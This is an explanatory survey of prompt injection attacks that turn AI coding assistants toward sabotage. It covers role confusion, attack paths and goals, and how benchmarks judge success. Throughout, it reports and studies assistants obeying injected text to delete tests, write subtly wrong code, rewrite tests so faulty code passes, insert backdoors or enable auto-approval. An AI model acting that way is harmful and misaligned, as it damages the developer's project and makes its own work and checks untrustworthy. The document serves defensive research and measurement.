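# Sabotage as an Attack Goal on AI Coding Assistants

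## How text can turn a coding assistant against its user

An AI coding assistant is a language model connected to tools that read and edit files, run commands and use a code-hosting service such as GitHub for a developer. Examples include Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the first generation of assistants to 2020–2022, when they only suggested the next lines of code, and the second to 2022–2024, when developers could discuss their code with a chatbot. Since about 2024, assistants have carried out whole tasks with little supervision.

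Much of what an assistant reads during such a task comes from people other than the developer. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in this material, and the assistant follows them although its user never gave them. Some attackers want passwords or access keys. Others want sabotage, which means damage to the correctness, safety or availability of the developer's code or project.

### One bug fix, from request to report

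Suppose a developer maintains a small library for converting dates. Someone who uses the library opens an issue, a public note on the project's GitHub page, reporting that 29 February comes out as 1 March. The developer asks the assistant to fix the bug described in the issue.

The harness, the software around the model, always places the developer's request inside a longer text called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Codex does this. The prompt contains general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and its permissions, and finally the developer's request. The model then produces either a closing message for the developer or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt without changing the earlier text,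 and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message.

In the date example, the first tool call might fetch the issue and any comments on it. Later calls search the repository (the project's folder of code and its history), open the file that contains the leap-year rule, change the rule and run the tests. If a test fails, the error output also goes into the prompt and the model tries again. The developer then reads a short report that the bug is gone. As Bolin points out, the code that the assistant has written or changed on the developer's machine is often the main product, more so than this report.

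Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same cycle into three phases, in which the assistant gathers context, acts, and verifies the result. Fixing a bug takes the assistant through all three repeatedly, and one task can chain together dozens of actions. The assistant uses each result to choose its next action. This is a large part of what makes it useful, but it also means that a sentence it reads in the second step can still affect what it does in the tenth.

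Claude Code can work with the project's files and version history and run any command the developer could run from the terminal. It saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the change. Anthropic notes that these copies cover only file changes, not actions on databases, deployed services or other remote systems.

The permission settings determine how much of this the developer watches. In Claude Code's manual mode, the assistant asks before it edits a file or runs most commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it classes as risky, so the developer is asked less often. According to Anthropic's security documentation, auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. The developer may well learn about many of the steps only afterward.

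### Why a sentence in a file can act as an order

By the time the model changes the leap-year rule, its prompt contains the developer's request, the vendor's instructions, a stranger's bug report, other strangers' comments, several source files and test output. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the small units that software splits text into before a model processes it.

Each part of the sequence is labelled with a role, such as "system" for the standing instructions, "user" for the person giving the task and "tool" for material that a tool has fetched. The roles stand for different degrees of authority. In the intended arrangement, as summarised in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system instructions outrank the user's messages, and the model should use tool output as information without following instructions in it. The assistant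 should therefore treat a bug report fetched through a tool only as evidence about the bug.

But nothing in the model enforces the arrangement. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem by comparing it with an older kind of attack. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, the attacker types part of a database command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's input separately so that the database cannot treat the input as a command.

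Language models have no equivalent place to separate instructions from data. They predict the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve the application, and the system treats it as an instruction instead of as data about the candidate. Developers can train models to give priority to real instructions and can mark outside text more clearly, but he regards these measures as an attempt to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

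Models learn to use role labels during training, so it is unclear why the labels don't work better. Ye and colleagues propose an explanation they call role confusion, in which models infer who is speaking from how a text sounds, and much less from its label. To test this, they built "role probes", simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations to estimate which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages of web text, wrapped in each of five role labels in turn. Because only the label varied, the probes could learn only how the label affects the model's activations.

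They then relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Across four models, the probes still gave "user" an average probability of between 76% and 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%. If the labels had determined the model's internal representation, the probes would have classified nearly all of this text as tool output. A stranger's comment that reads like a request from the developer may therefore be represented inside the model much as a real request would be.

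A second experiment linked the probe's reading to the agent's behaviour. Ye and colleagues had an agent summarise a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command fixed, varied the text that framed it, and recorded the probe's reading and the outcome in 1,000 attempts. The success rate was 2% where the command registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most.

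This is good evidence that role confusion matters, since the command was the same throughout. It is less clear that role confusion is the only cause. A change of framing could also make a model more compliant in some way that the probes do not measure, although the relation held when the researchers controlled for the role claimed in the framing. The four models they probed were also of moderate size, between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The command they used was for theft, and they did not test sabotage, though the proposed mechanism should apply to it too because it does not depend on what the command is for.

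Models do not obey every order they come across. In a smaller test of 100 attacks, Ye and colleagues found that a plain injected command to upload a secrets file succeeded 26% of the time on one model and at most 2% of the time on each of the others. They say a model might resist because it recognises that the text came from a tool and therefore carries no authority, or because it recognises the request as a familiar kind of attack. They argue that current models rely mostly on familiarity, which would explain why human testers who keep rewording their attacks eventually succeed against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

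If that is right, the protection depends on how closely a new attack resembles the old ones. This could be a particular problem for sabotage, because a request to change a function or remove a test is ordinary programming work, whereas a request to upload a secrets file is unusual during a bug fix. A model might therefore find sabotage harder to recognise as an attack, but this conjecture needs to be tested separately.

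### The attacker's way in and the attacker's aim

In such an attack, the developer assigns the task and bears the consequences, the assistant does the work, and the attacker supplies a piece of text. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls this "indirect prompt injection" when the text arrives through a resource that a third party controls. In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the instructions. NIST observes that in many indirect attacks the victim is the system's main user.

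The attacker needs few privileges. The least capable attacker that Maloyan and Namiot consider can post issues, comments and pull requests (proposed changes to the code) and publish web pages, but cannot access private repositories or change the assistant's system instructions. Strangers do post such attacks, but rarely. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) counts 43 in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, about one in every 3.3 million items.

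Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its extensive rights on behalf of somebody who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and advises designers to assume that some injections will get through and to limit what the model can do. A coding assistant acts with the developer's own rights. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, contrast this with a chatbot, where a successful injection produces a bad answer that the user can read and reject. A coding assistant can turn the same text into edited files, installed packages and executed commands.

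Whether an injection does harm depends on what it instructs the assistant to do. Suppose a stranger comments on the issue about 29 February, asking the assistant to end its report with a remark about the weather. The assistant fixes the bug and adds that it is raining. The injection has worked but harmed nobody. The comment is the injection path, the route by which the text reached the assistant, and the remark about the weather is the attack goal.

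An attacker could leave the comment in the same place and replace the request for a harmless weather remark with one for theft or sabotage. For theft, the request could be to copy a private settings file into a public reply. For sabotage, it could be to write a leap-year rule that goes wrong in the year 2100 or to delete the folder that holds the project's tests. The goal changes in these examples, but the path doesn't. The attacker could also keep the goal and change the path, by putting the weather request in the project's README file or the output of a test.

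Researchers have tended to sort their work by the route malicious text takes to the assistant. *CARI* (2026), for example, groups earlier studies under poisoned tool descriptions, reusable skills (packaged instructions for a type of task), issues and automated build workflows. Maloyan and Namiot also classify delivery routes, but they list attackers' objectives separately, in five classes that range from stealing data to disrupting development. The distinction matters when reading results, because an assistant that follows one malicious instruction may not follow another that arrives by the same route. If it obeys a comment about the weather, comments can steer it, but it might still refuse to delete a folder. It might also accept the faulty leap-year rule even if it refuses to give up a secret.

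In every harmful version of the example, an outsider orders the damage. These cases differ from an assistant's own mistakes and from a model doing harm on its own initiative. Anthropic's deployment guide lists mistakes and prompt injection as distinct causes of unintended actions.

### Where theft and sabotage fall

NIST's glossary entry for *information security* names three properties that protection should provide. Confidentiality means preserving the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and availability means timely and reliable access. A stranger who steals a developer's settings by reading the file breaches confidentiality, but leaves the file in place and unchanged. Sabotage breaches integrity, availability or both.

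NIST applies nearly the same three headings to indirect prompt injection, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality, but there they describe attacks on the AI system, which can make the word "integrity" confusing. An assistant that carries out a stranger's task has failed to do its own job properly, so its integrity has suffered in NIST's sense even if the task was harmless. An injection that leads to theft can therefore count as an integrity violation too, and NIST itself describes attacks that combine the two. The way to distinguish sabotage from theft is to look at what happened to the developer's project rather than to the assistant.

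Sabotage can harm integrity, availability, or both. If the assistant deletes the test folder, it harms both, because it destroys information and the developer can no longer use the tests. An instruction to carry out a long, pointless task before starting on the bug reduces only availability, because the developer has to wait but the code is unchanged. The faulty leap-year rule harms only integrity, because the library still runs but converts some dates incorrectly.

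## What counts as sabotage

Deleting a project's tests is plainly sabotage, and so is slipping in a leap-year rule that fails in 2100. It is less clear whether an assistant commits sabotage when it follows a stranger's instructions to install an old version of a package, add a line to a start-up file, or delete a folder that nobody needed. Researchers who study attacks on coding assistants have no shared way of deciding such cases, partly because their categories often mix sabotage with other kinds of attack.

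As a working definition, sabotage is damage to the correctness, safety or availability of the developer's code or project. The project includes tests, build settings, outside packages, version history, review decisions and cloud resources as well as source code. The developer depends on all of these, and an assistant may be able to change any of them.

### How existing lists divide attack goals

Maloyan and Namiot sort attackers' aims into data exfiltration, code injection, privilege escalation, denial of service and persistence, with no separate class for sabotage. Code injection covers malware, supply chain attacks, vulnerable code and backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access or control later. Denial of service covers disrupted workflows, wasted resources and "corrupting projects". A security hole is therefore code injection and a deleted test folder is denial of service, which is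 reasonable. The faulty leap-year rule fits less well. It is not malware and opens no security hole, so it presumably counts as corrupting the project, and therefore as denial of service, even though the library keeps running.

The label "code injection" also covers more than sabotage. Maloyan and Namiot classify five disclosed vulnerabilities in coding tools and label two of them, one in Cursor and one in Codex, as code injection. Both let an attacker run commands on the developer's machine. An attacker could use such a flaw to ruin a project, or to read a password file without changing the project's code.

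MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains an older and much larger list called ATT&CK, which catalogues how attackers behave. It separates techniques, which are what attackers do, from tactics, which are why they do it. Of the 15 tactics for company networks, Impact is the closest to sabotage. MITRE defines it as the attacker trying to "manipulate, interrupt, or destroy your systems and data". Its techniques include destroying or altering data, stopping services, locking people out of their accounts and disabling the backups a victim would need to recover. In one technique, the attacker changes the retention rules of a cloud storage area so that its contents are deleted automatically.

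Impact also includes acts that few people would call sabotage, such as stealing money or using the victim's computers for other work. But none of its techniques is specifically about source code, so anyone applying it to a coding assistant has to decide whether a changed function counts as "data manipulation".

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) compares 34 language models that can power many kinds of AI agents, including coding assistants. It lists six attack objectives: data exfiltration, content injection, decision and behaviour manipulation, denial of service, system and tool compromise, and content policy bypass, which means getting the model to produce forbidden material. Malicious code falls under content injection, along with phishing links and fake discounts. Getting the model to mark a real vulnerability as safe falls under decision and behaviour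 manipulation. Denial of service includes blocking normal operation and ending a task too early.

The list of attack goals from Bazinska and colleagues does not mention deleting files. They deliberately left out the traditional goals of computer attacks because they wanted goals specific to attacks on language models. An assistant needs a tool to delete anything, so deletion probably belongs under system and tool compromise, which includes calling a tool with unintended inputs.

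Other lists are shorter or have a different focus. *SYNCHAIN* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only three goals: privacy leakage, privilege tampering and unauthorised write. It studies attackers who tamper with the model before deployment, rather than prompt injection, but the goals would suit either threat. An unauthorised write succeeds when the agent makes, or clearly commits to making, a change to a local file that has nothing to do with its task. The usual target is a program file in the user's home folder. The attack can involve creating the file, replacing it, backing it up or making it executable.

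Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Their five attack goals are credential theft, persistence, data exfiltration, system compromise and denial of service. None of these covers lost files or worse code, although they warn in their introduction that a model might run a command that deletes critical files. They define denial of service as using up resources, for instance with infinite loops or excessive calls to a paid service, and rate it as less severe than data theft.

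| List | Damage it includes | What it merges | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot: five objectives | Vulnerable code, backdoors, corrupted projects, disrupted work | Corrupted projects with wasted resources; code added to a project with commands run on a machine | Falsified tests and reviews, at least by name |
| MITRE: Impact tactic | Destroyed or altered data, stopped services, blocked accounts, disabled recovery | Damage with stolen money and hijacked computing power | Backdoors and tampered packages, which come under other tactics |
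| Bazinska and colleagues: six objectives | Malicious code, blocked work, real vulnerabilities marked as safe | Malicious code with phishing links and false advertising | Deleted files, at least by name |
| Zhang and colleagues: three objectives | Writes to local files outside the task | Harmful writes with harmless ones | Obstructed work and falsified decisions; deletion, at least by name |
| Shan and colleagues: five goals | Exhausted resources | Disrupted work with higher bills | Wrong code, deleted files, falsified checks |

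### Four forms of damage

Most kinds of damage appear in at least one of these lists, but no list has them all. Sorting the damage by its effect on the project makes it easier to see what they omit, and gives four forms.

The simplest form of sabotage is destroying files or resources, such as a folder of tests, a database, part of the version history or a cloud server. How bad this is depends largely on whether the developer can recover what was lost, which is why the technique MITRE lists for disabling recovery matters so much. Deleting the source files is a nuisance if there is a good copy elsewhere, but it becomes a disaster if the assistant deleted that copy too.

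Obstructing work stops the developer from making progress but leaves everything in place. The assistant might refuse the task, stop halfway, repeat steps without getting anywhere or use up a paid allowance. MITRE's stopped services and locked accounts belong here, as does ending a task early, which Bazinska and colleagues list. The harm usually ends when the obstruction does, although a blocked release or an unexpected bill can have lasting effects.

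An assistant can also make code wrong or unsafe. Wrong code gives bad results in ordinary use, as the leap-year rule will when somebody enters a date in 2100. Unsafe code may give good results for years and do harm only when someone exploits it, for example by opening a file after the assistant removed the check on who may open it. It makes sense to group the two because in both cases the developer still has a program that runs and seems to work.

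The last form, falsifying the project's checks and decisions, is the easiest to overlook because the program may not change. Suppose the date library has a test that checks that 29 February 2100 is invalid. The assistant could rewrite the test to expect a valid date, so that the faulty rule passes. An assistant that reviews other people's changes could also approve a dangerous one, or close a report of a real vulnerability as a false alarm. The developer then makes decisions based on wrong information.

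MITRE's catalogue covers something close to this form under the tactic Defense Impairment, rather than under Impact. This tactic involves breaking security mechanisms, pipelines and tools so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that the April 2026 version split the old tactic of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The distinction is useful for a coding assistant because hiding a bad change from a test leaves the project's own checks intact, while making the test give the wrong answer damages them.

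One attack can take several of these forms. If the assistant writes the faulty rule and deletes the test that would have caught it, it has made the code wrong and destroyed a file. If it rewrites the test instead, it has also falsified a check. The developer may notice a missing test, but a rewritten one still appears in the list of passing tests.

### Cases near the boundary

A backdoor is perhaps the most important disputed case, because it damages the code and may also serve a later theft. Maloyan and Namiot list backdoors twice, under code injection when the attacker inserts them and under persistence when they provide continuing access. MITRE's catalogue covers them under at least two tactics, Persistence and Initial Access, neither of which is Impact. The definition of Persistence that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces on its page *Credential Access (TA0006)* includes replacing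 or hijacking legitimate code. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) classes tampering with an application's source code before customers receive it as Initial Access, which means getting into a network. Both classifications reflect the attacker's purpose, which is to use the backdoor as a way in.

The working definition counts a backdoor in the project's code as sabotage, because the code is less safe as soon as the backdoor is there, whatever the attacker later does with it. This holds even when the backdoor is preparation for a theft, because the harm to the code is separate from the theft. If the attacker never comes back, the developer has lost no secrets but still has unsafe code. A backdoor elsewhere on the machine, such as a scheduled program that opens a connection every night, endangers the developer but doesn't change the project, so it counts as persistence rather than sabotage.

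The same reasoning applies to start-up files. Many computers run a short script each time the user opens a terminal, and MITRE's *Unix Shell Configuration Modification* describes how attackers add commands to such scripts to establish persistence. Shan and colleagues also classify changed start-up scripts as persistence. Zhang and colleagues would count the change as an unauthorised write if it were unrelated to the task. The working definition excludes it as long as the script belongs to the developer's machine and the project still builds and runs as before. This exclusion doesn't cover a change to the project's own start-up script, because everyone who runs the project then runs the attacker's commands.

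Changing a settings file inside a project folder is a borderline case. Maloyan and Namiot describe a GitHub Copilot flaw, patched by Microsoft in August 2025, that let injected text turn on automatic approval of the assistant's actions. They class it as privilege escalation, but the setting was stored with the project and made any later injection there more dangerous. This seems to be sabotage in a weak sense, since it removes a safeguard from the project without breaking anything yet.

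In a dependency downgrade, the attacker gets the assistant to replace an outside package with an older version that has a known flaw. The change may be a single version number. Maloyan and Namiot would presumably call this code injection, because that class includes supply chain attacks and vulnerable code. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) has an entry for compromised dependencies, again under Initial Access, and gives the example of a group that put malicious dependencies into packages such as Axios. But a downgrade does not fit that entry very well, because the old version can be a genuine release that nobody has tampered with.

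Under the working definition, downgrading a package is sabotage if it makes the project less safe or stops something from working. An older version number is not enough to decide the case, because developers go back to older versions for good reasons, such as when a new release breaks the build. A flaw in an older version may also make no practical difference if it is in a part of the package that the project never uses.

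The definitions differ widely in how they treat an unwanted but harmless edit. Suppose the injected text gets the assistant to make a spare copy of a program file. Zhang and colleagues would count this as a success. Bazinska and colleagues use an even broader definition, at the level of the model. They write the model as a function *m* that turns a context *C* into an output *O*. In their definition, an attacker exploits a vulnerability if inserting an attack *a* gives a poisoned context *Cᵖ(a)* whose output *m(Cᵖ(a))* differs in any way from the normal output *m(C)*.

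Taken literally, that condition is too easy to meet, because a language model can give two different answers to the same context without any attack. Bazinska and colleagues therefore add a score between 0 and 1 for how close the output comes to what the attacker wanted. This makes the measure more useful, but the score still reflects how well the assistant obeyed the attacker rather than how much damage it did. For example, an assistant that writes a requested remark about the weather into a source file scores 1, even though the remark is harmless.

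The working definition excludes such edits. MITRE would include some of them, because its Impact tactic includes defacement, in which an attacker alters visible content to intimidate people or spread a message. An insulting line on a project's front page might qualify even if the code is unaffected. Counting it makes some sense, because the developer has to find the line, remove it and wonder what else has changed. Thousands of such lines would obstruct people's work, though a single one hardly does.

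Finally, the assistant might delete something the developer would have been glad to lose. Suppose a stranger comments that an old folder of generated files is obsolete, and the assistant removes it. MITRE's definition of data destruction requires an intent to interrupt availability, so an honest suggestion to tidy up falls outside it. If the folder really was useless, the deletion is not sabotage under the working definition either, because the developer has lost nothing of value. Acting without permission is still a failure of control, even if the result is welcome, and it may suggest that the assistant would also delete a folder that matters.

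### Intent, action and the developer's interest

The definitions classify these cases differently because they use different criteria. MITRE classifies mainly by what the attacker intends, while Zhang and colleagues classify by what the agent does. The working definition depends on whether the developer's code or project is worse off.

The same command can belong to different attacks, depending on the attacker's intent. An attacker might delete files to stop a release or to hide a break-in, and a defender who knows which can guess the next step. But developers seldom know, and may never learn why they lost their files. MITRE notes that attackers sometimes use Impact techniques as cover for stealing information. MITRE's *Financial Theft* describes the opposite deception, in which attackers pretend to be after money to divert attention from their real aim of destroying data.

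Actions are much easier to observe. A log can show that an assistant wrote to a file outside its task, without anyone having to infer the attacker's intent. But the action may have no connection with an attack. Shan and colleagues gave agents simple, innocent jobs to test for "scope creep", their term for doing more than necessary, such as reading related files when asked for only one. A write outside the task could also be scope creep. A definition based on actions can also miss harm inside the task. The faulty leap-year rule, for example, goes into the file that the developer asked the assistant to change.

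Judging sabotage by the developer's interest comes closest to why people worry about it, and handles the harmless edit and the useless folder sensibly. This standard is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to judge whether the project is worse than it would have been without the injected text, and developers don't always know what they would have wanted. For example, a developer who has forgotten about an old folder can't easily say whether its loss matters.

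It seems best to use all three facts, each for a different purpose. Intent separates sabotage from an honest suggestion that goes wrong. The action connects the injected text to a change or an interruption. The developer's interest determines whether that change or interruption did damage. In an experiment, intent is easy to establish because the researchers wrote the payload (the injected text or code) and know what they wanted it to do. The intent behind a real comment from a stranger may remain unclear.

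### How the definition changes a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 100 attacked runs on the date library, with five different outcomes in 20 runs each. The assistant deletes the test folder, writes the faulty leap-year rule into the file it was fixing, makes a needless backup copy in the home folder, adds a harmless-looking line to the terminal's start-up file, or ignores the attack.

These numbers are invented, but they show how little a percentage means without its definition. If success means writing to a file unrelated to the task, the backup copies and start-up files count, so the rate is 40%. The deletions don't count because they are not writes, nor do the faulty rules, because they are in a file related to the task. The working definition also gives 40%, but it counts the deletions and faulty rules instead, so the two rates have no runs in common.

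The difference between sabotage and an unauthorised write would affect decisions about protection. If a developer blocked all writes outside the project folder, the rate of unrelated writes would drop from 40% to zero, but the sabotage rate would stay at 40%. Someone who took "unauthorised write" to mean sabotage would wrongly think the problem was solved.

Broad classes cause a similar problem. A rate for denial of service, as Maloyan and Namiot define it, could describe assistants that waste an hour or assistants that corrupt a project, which call for different precautions. An overall score can hide even more. Bazinska and colleagues built their benchmark from ten kinds of agent, including a travel planner and a cycling coach. Only one is a coding assistant, and the attack on it tries to insert malicious code. A model could therefore score well overall and still be easy to steer into inserting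 malicious code, and whether it would delete files would not affect the score.

Reporting a separate rate for each of the four forms would avoid much of this confusion but would require more runs. In the invented benchmark, the deletion rate would be calculated from deletion attempts alone. If all 20 deletions came from 25 attempts, the assistant obeyed 80% of the time, which readers couldn't tell from the overall rate of 40%.

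## How a test decides that sabotage happened

An experimenter who wants to report deletions separately from faulty leap-year rules has to determine after every run which of the two happened, if either did. The procedure for this is called the success check, or an oracle in some papers. A success check for theft can be a few lines of code, but for sabotage the experimenter has to decide in advance what counts as a damaged project.

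### Why theft is easier to score

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents CIPR, a benchmark in which coding assistants work in 20 real repositories that the researchers have poisoned. Before each run, the researchers put a secret in a known place and start a mock server, which stands in for the attacker's computer and records every request it receives. The attack succeeds if a recorded request contains the secret, so nobody has to read the code or the conversation to judge the result.

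This check works well because the secret would not otherwise appear there. Even an assistant that fixes a bug badly doesn't send a planted string to an unknown server, so the rate at which the secret appears there without an attack should be close to zero. The experimenter also has only one place to look. An assistant that encoded the secret before sending it might escape a search for the exact string, but the experimenter can foresee this and search for the encoded forms too.

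Zhu and colleagues made theft the attacker's only goal, partly because it is measurable, and they acknowledge that CIPR doesn't cover harms such as destructive commands. Choosing only theft is sensible for one benchmark, but if many research groups choose their goals this way, evidence on theft will outgrow evidence on sabotage for reasons unrelated to how dangerous either is.

Sabotage often leaves no clear signal. For example, an attacker might get an assistant to write a leap-year rule that fails in 2100. The evidence is one line in a file that the developer asked the assistant to change, and the assistant could have written the same line by mistake. A check for whether sabotage succeeded therefore has to distinguish the attacker's damage from the work the developer wanted and from the assistant's own errors.

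### Checks that examine the project

The most direct check is to compare the project's files before and after the run. The experimenter computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, for every file and looks for hashes that have changed or disappeared. This reliably finds a deleted test folder. It can't show whether a change is harmful, because a legitimate bug fix also changes files, so it works best for files the assistant has no reason to touch.

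A file comparison also misses anything that happens outside the files, such as the deletion of a cloud database or the approval of a pull request. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this by running assistants in real but temporary GitHub repositories, then querying GitHub for the state of the repository. It uses this check for every outcome the query can settle, because a successful injection cannot corrupt the check.

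Planted marker values are useful for testing attacks that try to make the assistant run something. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), the injected text directs the assistant to a planted script that prints two unique markers. If the markers appear in the script's output, the script ran. The experimenter has to check that output rather than the whole log, because the markers could also appear in the log if the assistant only opened the script. Even when read correctly, the markers show only that the assistant obeyed the injected text, since printing them does no damage.

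Hidden tests check how the program behaves. The experimenter keeps them out of the assistant's reach and runs them after it has finished, so the assistant can't rewrite them to fit its code. A test for 29 February 2100 would expose the faulty rule, but the experimenter knows to include that date only because they wrote the attack. Tests that a developer wrote before the attack may include no dates beyond the present decade.

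An experimenter can test for unsafe code by running the altered program on an input that ought to be harmless. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) did this in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* for 36 programming tasks in C and C++. Each task has an input known to crash the program if a particular weakness is present. They count the assistant's code as secure if it compiles and the input no longer triggers an error detector built into the program. They separately run the developers' own tests to check whether the program still works.

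Passing the developers' tests is poor evidence that nobody has weakened the code. In every condition of the experiment, between 80% and 92% of the completed programs passed those tests, yet about one in seven pairs of programs written for the same task differed in security.

Running one crashing input detects only the weakness that input was made to trigger. An assistant could write that part of the program safely and add a vulnerability ten lines later, which the test would miss. Santos de Moura and colleagues also count programs that fail to compile as insecure. This is reasonable for a security benchmark, but a program that won't compile exposes nobody to an attack, so in a study of sabotage it would be better to count it as obstructed work.

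Static analysis inspects the code without running it. Tools such as CodeQL search for known dangerous patterns. This method doesn't need an input that crashes the program, and it can cover the whole project, including parts that no test reaches. It is less useful when the danger depends on context. For example, a function that omits a check may be harmless if another function has already done the check, but a tool that doesn't follow the connection will raise a false alarm. The leap-year rule would probably pass, since arithmetic that is wrong for one year in a century doesn't look like a security flaw. The experimenter also has to analyse the original code, or weaknesses that were already there will be counted as sabotage.

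Searching the command log shows what the assistant did during the run, including deleting a file and later restoring it, which a comparison of files would miss. However, the log may record a command without its effects. In half of CIPR's runs, the file that the assistant encounters only calls a second script elsewhere in the repository, and that script does the harm. If the assistant triggers that script by running the tests, the log may show only an ordinary test command.

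### Language models as judges

Some damage consists of a bad decision, which a test can't detect by searching for a string or a changed file. For example, if an assistant reviews a malicious change without flagging it, the repository may look the same as it would after an honest review of a good change. Isbarov and colleagues used a language model to judge these cases against written criteria, and they personally reviewed every verdict they reported.

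*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei et al., 2026) uses GPT-4o to judge all its attacks, which target agents that work with email, GitHub and Slack. The judge receives the attacker's objective, the user's real task, the agent's tool calls and their results, the agent's final answer and the state of the environment afterwards. Merely reading the injected text does not count as success. The agent must take the right kind of action, on relevant material and against the correct target, although the material needn't match the attacker's request exactly.

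These rules measure whether the attacker got what he wanted. That is nearly the same as measuring harm when an agent steals a named document, but sabotage can miss the attacker's goal and still do harm. Suppose a comment tells the assistant to delete the date library's tests, and it deletes the source folder by mistake. The judge should record the attack as a failure because the assistant missed the target, but the developer has still lost the source code, which is sabotage under the working definition.

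Model judges also make errors. Zhu and colleagues use one to decide whether an assistant explicitly warned the user about the attack, and they checked it against human annotators on 192 runs. The humans and the model each found 20 warnings (10.4%), but they agreed on only 17, because the model missed three real warnings and counted three that weren't there. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judge gives an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but six errors are weak evidence for that. The errors might not cancel out in a comparison between two assistants if one words its warnings less clearly.

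The judge may also read text that the attacker wrote, and injected instructions that can mislead the assistant might mislead the judge too. It therefore seems sensible to use a file comparison or a test wherever one can determine the result, and to use a model only for the rest.

### Attempts, completed actions and lasting damage

An assistant may try to delete the test folder and find that it lacks permission. It may delete the folder, only for the developer to restore it from the version history in a minute. Or it may delete the folder and leave no good copy. Counting attempts gives the highest sabotage rate, counting completed deletions gives a lower one, and counting lasting losses gives the lowest.

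*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program of the same name that revises an injected text after each failure and tries again. In one experiment, the program attacked Claude Code running a model called MiniMax-M2.1, with nine goals. A run scores 3 ("Success") if the assistant carries out the whole goal, 2 ("Partial") if it carries out some of it, 1 ("Detected") if it notices the attack and refuses, and 0 ("Ignored") if nothing happens.

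Fixed rules assign these grades by searching the assistant's output for words such as "malicious" and "refuse". When the goal involves running a command or writing or creating a file, the rules also check the file system, because an assistant can report having created a file when it hasn't. The word search is cruder, since an assistant that says it found nothing malicious uses the same word as one that recognised the attack.

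Three of the nine goals were to write, create or modify a file. Chen and colleagues report that all three reached Partial but not Success, so the success rate for file changes is 0 out of 3, or 3 out of 3 if partial actions count. Averaging the grades doesn't solve this, because it treats a partly executed goal as two-thirds of a success, which may be far too much for a file that the assistant never finished writing. The best version of IterInject averaged 2.44 across the nine goals, or 81% of the maximum, although it fully achieved only five of them, or 56%.

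The scale also suits attackers better than developers. Detected scores higher than Ignored because it gives the program feedback it can use, whereas a developer would usually prefer to hear about the attack. Runs that exceed 120 seconds count as Ignored. This is harmless for most goals, but if an attack aimed to trap the assistant in endless work, the rule would record complete success as no effect. A check for obstructed work has to measure time or money instead, for example with a cost ratio like the one in *CARI*.

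Lee and colleagues also grade unsuccessful attacks from 1 to 9, but they use these grades only to guide the search for a better attack. An attack that gets the agent to call the right tool with the wrong recipient might score 7 or 8 and still count as a failure in the published success rate.

Whether an attempt becomes a completed action depends on the environment as well as the model. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live GitHub runs with three older benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools. Of the 69 attack routes they tested, 14 worked in the live runs. AgentDojo identified 4 of these 14 and wrongly predicted success for 8 of the 55 that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Because most did, their predictions were correct for 79.7% of the routes, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo.

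The errors went in both directions because the simulated machines lacked details of the real ones. Some had no stored credential for the assistant to find, and none had the restrictions that block certain actions on GitHub. Isbarov and colleagues point out that nobody designed these benchmarks for this setting. The same problem should arise with sabotage, since a simulated deletion can succeed even when file ownership would block the real one.

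Lasting damage is harder still to measure, because a check that runs when the assistant stops doesn't show what the developer can recover. An experimenter could try to restore the project from its version history and backups, and count only what stays lost. It also matters whether the developer finds out about the damage in time. In CIPR, adding skills and security rules to the assistant's instructions raised the rate of warnings from 10.5% to 14.8% but left the theft rate almost unchanged, at 22.3% compared with 22.6%. Zhu and colleagues explain that the warning often comes after the malicious code has run. By then the developer can't undo the theft of a secret, but might well be able to recover a deleted folder.

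### One try or many

The usual summary of such an experiment is the attack success rate, or ASR:

*ASR = successful runs / attacked runs*

An attack's success rate depends on which runs count as attacked. When Codex, using GPT-5.4, ran the tests in CIPR's poisoned repositories, the attack succeeded in 44.7% of all runs. The assistant opened the poisoned file in only 72.3% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 51.3% of those. Runs in which the assistant opened the file and the attack succeeded therefore make up about 37% of the total, so nearly 8 percentage points of the overall rate must come from runs in which the assistant never opened the file. Presumably the test command executed it anyway. Those runs harmed the user, but they are weak evidence of whether the model obeys injected text.

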